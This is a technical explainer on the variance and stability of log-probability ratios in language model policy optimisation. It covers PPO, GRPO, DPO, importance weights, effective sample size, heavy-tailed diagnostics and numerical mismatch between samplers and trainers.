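# Variance and Stability of Log-Probability Ratios in Language Model Policy Optimisation

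## Log-probability ratios and where language model training uses them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning or preference training. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while preference training uses pairs of answers ranked by people or other models. Both methods compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same text, using either the ratio of those probabilities or its logarithm. The two models are usually closely related, such as one network before and after an update, or a trained model and the frozen copy from which it started. On long answers,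 the ratio or its logarithm can vary so widely that a few extreme values dominate an update, which sometimes causes training to break down.

### The probability of a response

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model generates a response one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

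$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product of a few hundred probabilities below one can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so software stores its logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of the individual probabilities. Natural logarithms are measured in nats.

The policy under training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and the model it is compared with is $\mu$. The *log-ratio* of a token is $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and its exponential is the *token ratio*. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The exponential of that sum is the *sequence ratio*, which equals the product of the token ratios.

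Here is a response of five tokens, before and after an update:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Token ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | +0.095 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.10 | +0.095 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −0.011 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 | +0.405 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −0.034 |
| Whole response | 0.0054 | 0.0094 | 1.74 | +0.551 |

The response has become about 1.74 times as likely, although the geometric mean of the token ratios is only $e^{0.551/5} \approx 1.12$. Token 4 accounts for about three quarters of the total log-ratio. Its probability rose by five percentage points, as did token 1's, but from 0.10 instead of 0.50. The same change in probability has a larger effect on the ratio when the token was initially less likely.

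### From the policy gradient to PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. The reward $R$ may come from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, or from a check that a mathematical answer is correct. Nobody can enumerate all possible responses and differentiate the average directly. The way round this, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, is the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. It turns the gradient into an average that sampling can estimate, the *policy gradient*:

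$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

In practice, for each response in a batch, the training software finds the change in weights that would make the response more likely and multiplies that change by the response's reward. It then averages the results over the batch.

Raw rewards make this average noisy. If every answer earns between 10 and 11 points, the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability is multiplied by at least 10, and only the small differences between rewards show which answers are better. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, removes the part that the rewards share. The expected gradient does not change as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen, because the token probabilities sum to one and so $\nabla \log \pi$ averages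 to zero under $\pi$. The reward minus the baseline estimates the *advantage* $A_t$, which is how much better the outcome is than the policy's average.

The formula holds only for responses that come from the current policy. Generating responses is expensive, so developers like to make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the batch belongs to an older policy. Importance sampling repairs the mismatch by reweighting:

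$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, f(y) \Big].$$

A response that has become twice as likely since it was generated counts double. The ratio in this role is an *importance weight*.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robotics and video games, applies the ratio step by step, which for a language model means token by token. It maximises the average of

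$$\min\big( r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t \big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.2, for instance. Before the first update $r_t$ equals one and its gradient equals that of the log-probability, so PPO starts out in the direction of the policy gradient. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio has left the interval in the direction that the advantage favours. This takes away the incentive for further movement but does not hold the ratio itself inside the interval, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out.

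Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. The clipped objective with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the unclipped objective, the ratio times the advantage, averaged −0.39. One task, a running robot, made that average negative, and the networks were much smaller than language models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about language model training. The result does show that repeated updates on one batch can leave a policy worse than random.

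Many developers of reasoning models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. For each prompt it takes $G$ responses and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ then shares the advantage $A_i$. GRPO maximises the average, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses, of

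$$\min\big( r_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_i \big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

The last term measures drift from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets its strength.

The original GRPO run used 64 responses per prompt and made only one update per batch. The ratio is then exactly one whenever the software computes a gradient, so it corrects nothing and the clip never acts. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested this case on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With one update per batch, a three-billion-parameter model improved for a while and then collapsed, having moved far from its starting point. Training can therefore collapse without extreme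 values of the PPO ratio.

### Three denominators

Training compares the policy with three different models, and the resulting quantities are easy to mix up because all three models may be copies of one network.

| Denominator | What it is | Form used | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | The trainer's weights just before the current updates | Token ratio | Clipping and reweighting in PPO and GRPO |
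| Sampler | The model and software that generated the response | Token or sequence ratio | Importance weight |
| Reference policy | A frozen model, usually the starting point of training | Log-ratio times $\beta$ | KL penalty; implicit reward |

In textbook PPO, the old policy and the sampler are the same, but in language model systems they usually differ. A fast inference program generates the responses, and a separate training program, the *trainer*, computes the gradients. The two programs round and order their calculations differently, so they give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. This affects mixture-of-experts models most, because they send each token through only a few of their many parallel sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks process the token, and therefore its probability.

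Many implementations treat the trainer's old policy as the source of the data, although the sampler generated it. *Rollout Correction*, in the documentation for the training library verl, links this error to collapse. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write a GRPO objective that separates the old policy from the sampler. It clips the ratio of the current policy to the old policy, both computed by the trainer, and multiplies the clipped term by the ratio of the old policy to the sampler. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, describes the same method and another that takes less compute, which skips the old policy and clips the ratio of the current policy to the sampler.

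In logarithms the product of the two ratios becomes a sum. Let $q$ be the sampler's probability for a token and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the weights the sampler was using. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the token's log-ratio exactly:

$$\log \pi_\theta - \log q = \underbrace{\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}} - \log q}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

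The *policy lag* arises because the trainer's weights have changed since the sampler received its copy. The *numerical discrepancy* arises because the two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights. Suppose the sampler in the five-token example had drawn token 4 with probability 0.12, while the trainer computes 0.10 from the same old weights and 0.15 from the new ones. The policy lag is +0.405, the numerical discrepancy is −0.182 and the total is +0.223. The correct importance weight for the token is therefore 0.15/0.12 = 1.25, not the 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 that the policy lag alone would give.

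The reference policy is instead used in a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This divergence is the expected log-ratio between the two policies on the policy's own responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the answers from narrowing to a few high-scoring ones. PPO for language models usually subtracts $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward, whereas GRPO puts an estimate of the divergence directly into the objective. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

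Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It uses $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio to the reference policy as an *implicit reward*, which follows from the same KL-penalised objective. The *margin* is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the old probabilities in the table were those of a reference policy and $\beta$ were 0.1, the response would have an implicit reward of 0.055. Against a rejected response with a log-ratio of −0.3, the margin would be 0.085, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first response would be 52 per cent. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its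 loss contains neither an old policy nor a sampler.

An importance weight exponentiates the log-ratio, while the KL penalty on rewards and the implicit reward use it without exponentiating it. This difference matters a lot for outliers. For example, one token with a log-ratio of 4 adds 4 to the response's log-ratio but multiplies its sequence ratio by about 55.

### Bias, variance and the harm that noise does

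An estimator is a rule for working out an unknown quantity from a sample. Its *bias* is the gap between the true value and the average of its results over many samples. Its *variance* measures how widely those results scatter around their average.

Whether a biased importance weight gives a more accurate estimate than an unbiased one depends on how much data each update uses. Suppose a sampler produces some token with probability 0.01, the current policy would produce it with probability 0.05, and the task is to estimate that 0.05 from the sampler's output. The exact weight is 5, and the estimate it gives is correct on average over many batches. In batches of 50, however, about 60 per cent contain no appearance of the token and give an estimate of 0, while a single appearance gives 0.10, so every batch is off by at least 0.05. Capping the weight at 2 biases the estimate, lowering its average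 to 0.02, but reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.07 to 0.04 because the estimates vary much less between batches. With 5,000 samples, the exact weight is more accurate, with an error of about 0.007 compared with 0.03 for the capped weight.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable Asynchrony* that the main problem with importance sampling for language models is variance on finite batches, not bias. In ordinary supervised training, a noisy gradient mostly slows training, because the data stay the same and later batches correct the error. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data, so this correction can fail. If one response has an importance weight of 50, it dominates the update, which may move the policy further than the gradient is reliable. The changed policy then generates the next batch. Good answers that it no longer produces are missing from the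 data, so nothing in later batches raises their probability again.

Huang and colleagues describe a run that fits this account. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a sampler up to ten updates behind the trainer. A few responses came to dominate the updates, after which the KL divergence between sampler and trainer rose sharply and both reward and test accuracy fell abruptly. The order of events in one run does not prove the cause, though they also report similar collapses on other tasks.

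Systematic error can compound in the same way. Li and colleagues describe a loop in which policy lag biases one update, and that bias carries into the next update and increases its lag. The numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant in their runs, so it biased the updates by a nearly fixed amount and did not drive the loop.

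## Why the variance of a sequence ratio grows with length

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that small per-token differences between two models accumulate over the long records that agents produce, until the sequence ratios span several orders of magnitude. The variance of the log-ratio grows roughly in proportion to length, while the variance of the sequence ratio grows exponentially. At 10,000 tokens, the log-ratio can be of ordinary size while the sequence ratio is far too noisy to use as a weight.

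### The log-ratio as a sum

Let $\mu$ be the sampler, $\pi$ the policy under training, $h_t$ the prompt together with the tokens before position $t$, and $d_t$ the log-ratio of the token at that position. When the sampler draws the token, the average of $d_t$ at a given prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[d_t \mid h_t] = \sum_v \mu(v \mid h_t) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid h_t)}{\mu(v \mid h_t)} = -k_t,$$

where $k_t$ is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, taken under the sampler. A KL divergence is never negative, so the log-ratio tends to drift downwards on the sampler's own responses. Adding and subtracting $k_t$ separates this drift from the noise around it:

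$$S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_t + k_t)}_{\text{noise } M_T} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t}_{\text{drift } K_T}.$$

The noise $M_T$ is a martingale, which means that each step has mean zero given everything before it. The steps may depend on one another, but they are uncorrelated, so the variance of $M_T$ is exactly the sum of the average variances at each position. This sum grows roughly in proportion to length if the average variance is about the same at every position.

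Dependence between tokens affects the variance through the drift. If the KL divergence were the same at every prefix, $K_T$ would be fixed and add no variance. Suppose instead that half the prompts in a batch lead to text with a divergence of 0.001 nats per token and the other half to text with 0.002. For small log-ratios, the variance of a token's log-ratio is about twice its KL divergence, so the noise has a variance of about 3 at 1,000 tokens and 30 at 10,000. The variance of the drift rises from 0.25 to 25, because a persistent difference in divergence adds up in proportion to length, and its variance therefore grows with length squared. The total variance rises from 3.25 to 55, about seventeenfold, when the length increases tenfold.

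In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the log-ratio on 217,454 responses from a training run on mathematics problems. Its standard deviation was approximately 0.0304 nats times the square root of the response's length in tokens, or about 3 nats at 10,000 tokens. The distribution was very close to normal within two standard deviations of its mean and had slightly heavier tails beyond that. They also derive normality from a central limit theorem by treating the model as a Markov chain whose state is the text in its context window. The measurement is better evidence than the derivation, because the theorem applies in the limit of very long sequences and a response usually ends before it has filled the window once.

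The mean Mao and colleagues report fits the normal curve less well. The ratio must average one on the old policy's own responses, so a normal log-ratio with this spread must average −4.6 nats at 10,000 tokens. They found means small enough to treat as zero. Either the upper tail was much thinner than a normal curve implies, or the responses did not come exactly from the old policy, since a separate inference program generated them. Their fit describes the middle of the distribution, and extending it to the extremes is a guess.

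### The lognormal model

A simple model still shows how fast the sequence ratio deteriorates. The sequence ratio $w = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ averages exactly one under the sampler, because

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1,$$

provided the sampler can produce every response that the policy can. Assume that token log-ratios are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$. For a normal variable $X$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of $e^{aX}$ is $e^{am + a^2 v/2}$. Each token ratio averages one only if the mean log-ratio is $-s^2/2$, so the log-ratio of a response has mean $-Ts^2/2$ and variance $Ts^2$. Setting $a = 2$ gives the second moment of the ratio:

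$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = e^{-Ts^2 + 2Ts^2} = e^{Ts^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w) = e^{Ts^2} - 1.$$

The *effective sample size* translates this variance into a number of responses. For a batch of $B$ responses with weights $w_1, \dots, w_B$ it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four weights of 1 give an effective sample size of 4, but weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, which have the same sum, give 1.17 because one response supplies nearly the whole average. Huang and colleagues note that when the weights are only weakly correlated with the gradients, the variance of the weighted gradient is about that of a single response's gradient divided by the effective sample size. As the batch size $B$ grows, the effective sample size divided by $B$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, which is $e^{-Ts^2}$ in the lognormal model.

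With $s = 0.05$, a typical token ratio lies within about 5 per cent of one. The model then gives these values:

| Tokens | Standard deviation of log-ratio | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Variance of ratio | Effective sample fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.000004 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ |

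At 100 tokens, the variance of the ratio is close to the variance of the log-ratio $S$, 0.25, because $e^{S}$ is close to $1 + S$ when $S$ is small. At 1,000 tokens, a batch of 512 responses averages out noise about as well as 42 equally weighted ones. At 10,000 tokens, the median ratio is below four in a million, far below the mean, and the 0.6 per cent of responses with a ratio above one supply more than 99 per cent of the mean. One or two responses therefore determine the update in a typical batch, while many others contribute almost nothing.

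Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had this problem even without any lag between sampler and trainer. Their model writes a second answer after reading a critique of its first, and they want to use the second answer to train the model to respond well without a critique. The exact weight is the second answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. They point out that the variance depends on the second moment of this ratio, not on its logarithm, so even a moderate shift in the prompt can make the weights heavy-tailed for a long answer.

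### Second moments without the normal assumption

The second moment corresponds to two standard measures of how far apart distributions are. The *chi-square divergence* $\chi^2(\pi \| \mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)^2]$ equals the variance of the ratio. The *Rényi divergence of order 2* is $D_2(\pi \| \mu) = \log \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. In a large batch, then,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{B} \to \frac{1}{1 + \chi^2(\pi \| \mu)} = e^{-D_2(\pi \| \mu)}.$$

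Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token ratios are independent, the variance of the sequence ratio is $\prod_t (1 + \chi_t^2) - 1$, where $\chi_t^2$ is the average chi-square divergence at position $t$. The variance still grows exponentially with length, even without assuming a normal distribution.

Dropping independence as well does not change this. If $w_t$ is the ratio of the first $t$ tokens, taking the average over token $t$ at a fixed prefix gives

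$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w_t^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[ w_{t-1}^2 \, (1 + \chi^2(h_t)) \big].$$

If the divergence $\chi^2(h_t)$ is at least $c$ at every prefix, the second moment after $T$ tokens is at least $(1+c)^T$. The second moment grows especially quickly if the divergence is larger at prefixes that already have a large ratio, because the factor $w_{t-1}^2$ gives those prefixes the most weight.

The normal model tends to underestimate the variance of individual token ratios. In experiments where the sampler kept its initial weights while the trainer continued to update, Li and colleagues found that 1 per cent of tokens accounted for 78 per cent of the summed policy lag at step 5, but only 11 per cent by step 40. In one of their models, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch three steps earlier than expected under a normal distribution.

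Concentrating the log-ratio's variance in a few tokens reduces the effective sample size, even when the total variance stays the same. Suppose that one token in 1,600 has a log-ratio of +2 or −2 and all others have a log-ratio of zero. The variance per token is about 0.0025, as with $s = 0.05$, but the effective sample fraction at 1,000 tokens falls from 0.08 to 0.03.

### How many responses are enough

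The variance gives a sufficient sample size, which can be far larger than the necessary one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the required number is roughly the exponential of a KL divergence, if the log-ratio is concentrated around its mean. The divergence is $L = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]$, taken under the target distribution, which here is the policy. Let $I$ be the policy's average of some function $f$, let $I_n$ be its importance-weighted estimate from $n$ samples, and let $\|f\|$ be the root-mean-square value of $f$ under the policy. For $n = e^{L+t}$ with $t \geq 0$,

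$$\mathbb{E}\,|I_n - I| \;\leq\; \|f\| \Big( e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\pi(\log w > L + t/2)} \Big).$$

The converse result uses $f = 1$ everywhere, so the correct answer is 1. With $n = e^{L-t}$ samples, the probability that the estimate is at least $1 - \delta$ is at most $e^{-t/2} + P_\pi(\log w \leq L - t/2)/(1-\delta)$. When $n$ is far below $e^L$, the estimate is usually much too low.

In the lognormal model, the policy's own responses have a mean log-ratio of $+Ts^2/2$, so $L$ is 12.5 at 10,000 tokens with $s = 0.05$. The threshold is $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000 responses, whereas the second moment gives $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The mean ratio comes mostly from responses with a log-ratio near +12.5, five standard deviations above the sampler's average. The second moment comes mostly from responses with a log-ratio near +37.5, ten standard deviations above that average. No feasible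 batch would contain these responses, and they contribute almost nothing to the mean.

Jensen's inequality implies that the threshold $e^{L}$ is never larger than $1 + \chi^2$. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) adds that the gap between them can be arbitrarily wide, because averaging the logarithm of the weights reduces the influence of rare large ones. A smaller example from Chatterjee and Diaconis amounts to a language with two words and responses of 100 tokens, in which the sampler picks the first word with probability 0.5 and the target distribution with probability 0.7. Their formulas give about 3,700 samples by the KL criterion and 2.8 million by the variance criterion.

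The threshold holds only on a logarithmic scale. Chatterjee and Diaconis allow a margin on either side of its logarithm equal to the typical fluctuation of the log-ratio. This is 5 nats in the 10,000-token case, so the transition runs from about $e^{7.5}$ to $e^{17.5}$ responses, or 1,800 to 40 million. In a batch of 270,000, the largest ratio is typically around 20,000, and responses with ratios below that contribute only about 30 per cent of the true mean. Reinforcement learning batches usually hold hundreds or thousands of responses, so exact sequence weights at this length and spread are impractical by either criterion.

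Rare correct answers raise the requirement further. To estimate the probability of a rare event with a small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis restrict the target distribution to that event. If correctness is unrelated to the ratio and the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, this restriction adds $\log 100$ to the KL divergence and so multiplies the threshold by 100. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) seeks an exact condition, starting from Chatterjee and Diaconis's bounds.

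### Heavy tails in a finite vocabulary

For language models, a heavy-tailed weight is one where values too rare to appear reliably in a batch supply much of the mean or the variance. In statistics, the term often means that the variance is infinite, which is impossible for a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length. Such a model has finitely many responses, and if the sampler gives each of them a positive probability, every ratio and every moment is finite. The range of ratios can still be very wide. If every token's log-ratio lies between $-c$ and $c$, the ratio for a sequence of $T$ tokens lies between $e^{-cT}$ and $e^{cT}$, as *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) notes. With $c = 0.1$ and 1,000 tokens, the upper bound is about $3 \times 10^{43}$.

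The condition of positive probability can also fail. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing. For example, top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability $p$. If the policy still gives probability to responses that contain discarded tokens, reweighting cannot account for those responses because the sampler never generates them. The average ratio then falls below one, and the estimate is biased.

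If a token at some prefix has probability 0.01 under the trainer and 0.00001 under the sampler, its ratio is 1,000 and it contributes $0.00001 \times 1{,}000^2 = 10$ to the second moment of the token ratio. If the trainer and sampler agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens, those tokens contribute about 1, and the true effective sample fraction is 0.09. A batch of 10,000 tokens drawn at this prefix has probability $(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$ of not containing the rare token. In those batches, every observed ratio is 0.99 and the measured effective sample fraction is 1. If the token appears once, the measured fraction drops to 0.012.

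Nine batches in ten therefore show no sign of a problem, and their average ratio is nearly correct at 0.99. Missing the token does little harm if it matters no more than any other, but it does more harm if the token starts the only correct solutions. The batch that contains the token has a different problem, because the token multiplies the weight of its entire response by 1,000.

A measured effective sample size also cannot show how bad an extreme case is, because the formula never returns less than one response. A batch of 512 therefore cannot give a fraction below about 0.002, even when the true fraction is $10^{-11}$. A low measured value is good evidence of trouble, but a high one may only mean that the batch missed the large ratios.

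### Diagnosing the tail from a batch

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a general version of this warning for the estimated variance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below it, however different the distributions are. Their bound on that size is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result is conceptual rather than practical. In their two-word example, however, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including small samples where the estimate was wrong.

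They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated batches, and accepting the estimate only when this average is small, say below 0.01. In the same example, this check correctly rejected estimates from small samples, which had not converged. The check can also fail. In a case they give that is much like the rare token, the target distribution puts half its probability on one point out of $N$, while the sampler draws all points equally often. A sample that is large but still much smaller than $N$ usually misses that point, so all the observed weights are equal and the largest share is small, although the estimate has not converged.

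*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines an effective sample size as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights, which matches the KL criterion. For the four weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 it gives 1.42, compared with 1.17 for the usual effective sample size, because it penalises a dominant weight less. Both use only observed weights, so neither can detect large weights missing from the sample.

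Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, extract more information from the largest weights by examining how fast they grow. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold $u$, with density

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 + k\,\frac{w-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k - 1}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of excesses over the threshold, and the shape $k$ sets how slowly the tail declines. For positive $k$, the probability that a weight exceeds a large value $w$ falls in proportion to $w^{-1/k}$, so only moments of order below $1/k$ are finite. The fit uses the largest $\min(B/5, 3\sqrt{B})$ of the $B$ weights, which is about 95 in a batch of 1,000.

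| Shape $k$ | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Plain importance sampling is very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but errors grow as $k$ nears 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite; smoothed weights still give useful estimates |
| 0.7 to 1 | The mean exists, but convergence is too slow to be practical |
| 1 or more | Neither the variance nor the mean exists |

The method of Vehtari and colleagues also replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which reduces variance but adds some bias. They tested it on two exponential distributions whose ratio has infinite variance. The unsmoothed estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, while the smoothed ones were more stable.

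For language models, $k$ describes the tail over the range that a batch covers, although the entries about infinite moments are not literally true. In the lognormal model with $s = 0.05$ and a batch of 1,000 responses, the fitted $k$ is, by a rough calculation, near 0 at 100 tokens, a little over 0.5 at 1,000 and about 2 at 10,000. A lognormal distribution has finite moments of every order, but at 10,000 tokens the tail visible in the batch behaves like that of a distribution without a mean. The fitted $k$ clearly detects this problem, but it cannot detect one caused by a token that never appears in the batch.

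### Which tokens vary most

The spread per token, $s$, averages over tokens that behave very differently. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, a 2026 paper, derives the variance of a token's ratio from the change that an update makes to the logits, the scores that a model computes for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $z_v$ into probabilities $p_v$ proportional to $e^{z_v/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated they are. If an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta_v$, the ratio of the new to the old probability of token $v$ is approximately

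$$\rho_v \approx 1 + \frac{1}{\tau}\Big( \Delta_v - \sum_j p_j \Delta_j \Big).$$

To a first approximation, the change in a token's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits, since adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. For a token with probability 0.99, that average consists almost entirely of the token's own logit change, so the two terms nearly cancel. An unlikely token contributes little to the average, so very little of its logit change cancels.

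To obtain a variance, the derivation assumes that the logit changes average zero, have a common variance $\sigma_z^2$ and are uncorrelated. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho_v) \approx \frac{\sigma_z^2}{\tau^2}\Big[ (1-p_v)^2 + \sum_{j \neq v} p_j^2 \Big] \approx \kappa^2 (1-p_v)^2.$$

The remaining sum lies between zero and $(1-p_v)^2$, so it changes the result by at most a factor of two, and the constant $\kappa^2$ includes its average effect. The variance is nearly zero for a token with probability near one and rises towards $\kappa^2$ as the probability falls. Most of this rise occurs among fairly likely tokens. The factor $(1-p)^2$ goes from 0.01 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.81 at 0.1, and increases by less than a quarter as the probability falls further.

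The same paper tests the formula on 54,173 tokens grouped into 20 bins by probability. The fitted variance was $0.00501\,(1-p)^{1.90}$, and the exponent, with an uncertainty of 0.14, is consistent with the predicted 2. The fit gives a standard deviation of 0.07 at $p = 0.01$, 0.037 at 0.5, 0.008 at 0.9 and 0.0009 at 0.99. The assumption of uncorrelated changes is crude, because an update alters all the logits through shared weights. The first-order formula also holds only for small changes, so it describes the ordinary spread of ratios but not a token whose ratio is 1,000.

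The number of uncertain tokens therefore predicts the noise in a sequence ratio better than length does. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens might have 800 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.5. If the tokens are treated as independent, the fitted formula gives a log-ratio variance of about 0.27, and 99.8 per cent of it comes from the 200 uncertain tokens. Adding another 800 tokens with probability 0.99 would almost double the length but barely change the variance.

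## Numerical disagreement between the sampler and the trainer

*Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) reported a numerical discrepancy between the inference program vLLM and the training library FSDP. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) traced the discrepancy to the arithmetic of the two programs, to quantisation and to kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The two programs agree closely on most tokens, and problems come from the few on which they disagree strongly. Mixture-of-experts models seem to produce far more of these tokens than dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

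### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. BF16, the 16-bit format common in language model training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Kernels usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller, but the order still affects the result.

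The sampler produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes a finished response in parallel, so each uses kernels suited to its task. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing a kernel would not be enough to remove the disagreement. Some kernels add partial sums in whatever order the processors finish them. Others divide up the work differently for different batch sizes, so a token's probability can depend on how many other responses the sampler is handling.

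In one example from a model with eight billion parameters, the sampler, which always picked its most likely token, generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the trainer's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 0.56. In one training run on a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability per token was small, but the largest in a batch sometimes came close to 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

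Quantisation stores the sampler's numbers in fewer bits to make generation faster. This widens the gap between the sampler and the trainer, which keeps more precise numbers. Li and colleagues measured a discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token with an 8-bit sampler and less than 0.001 with a 16-bit one.

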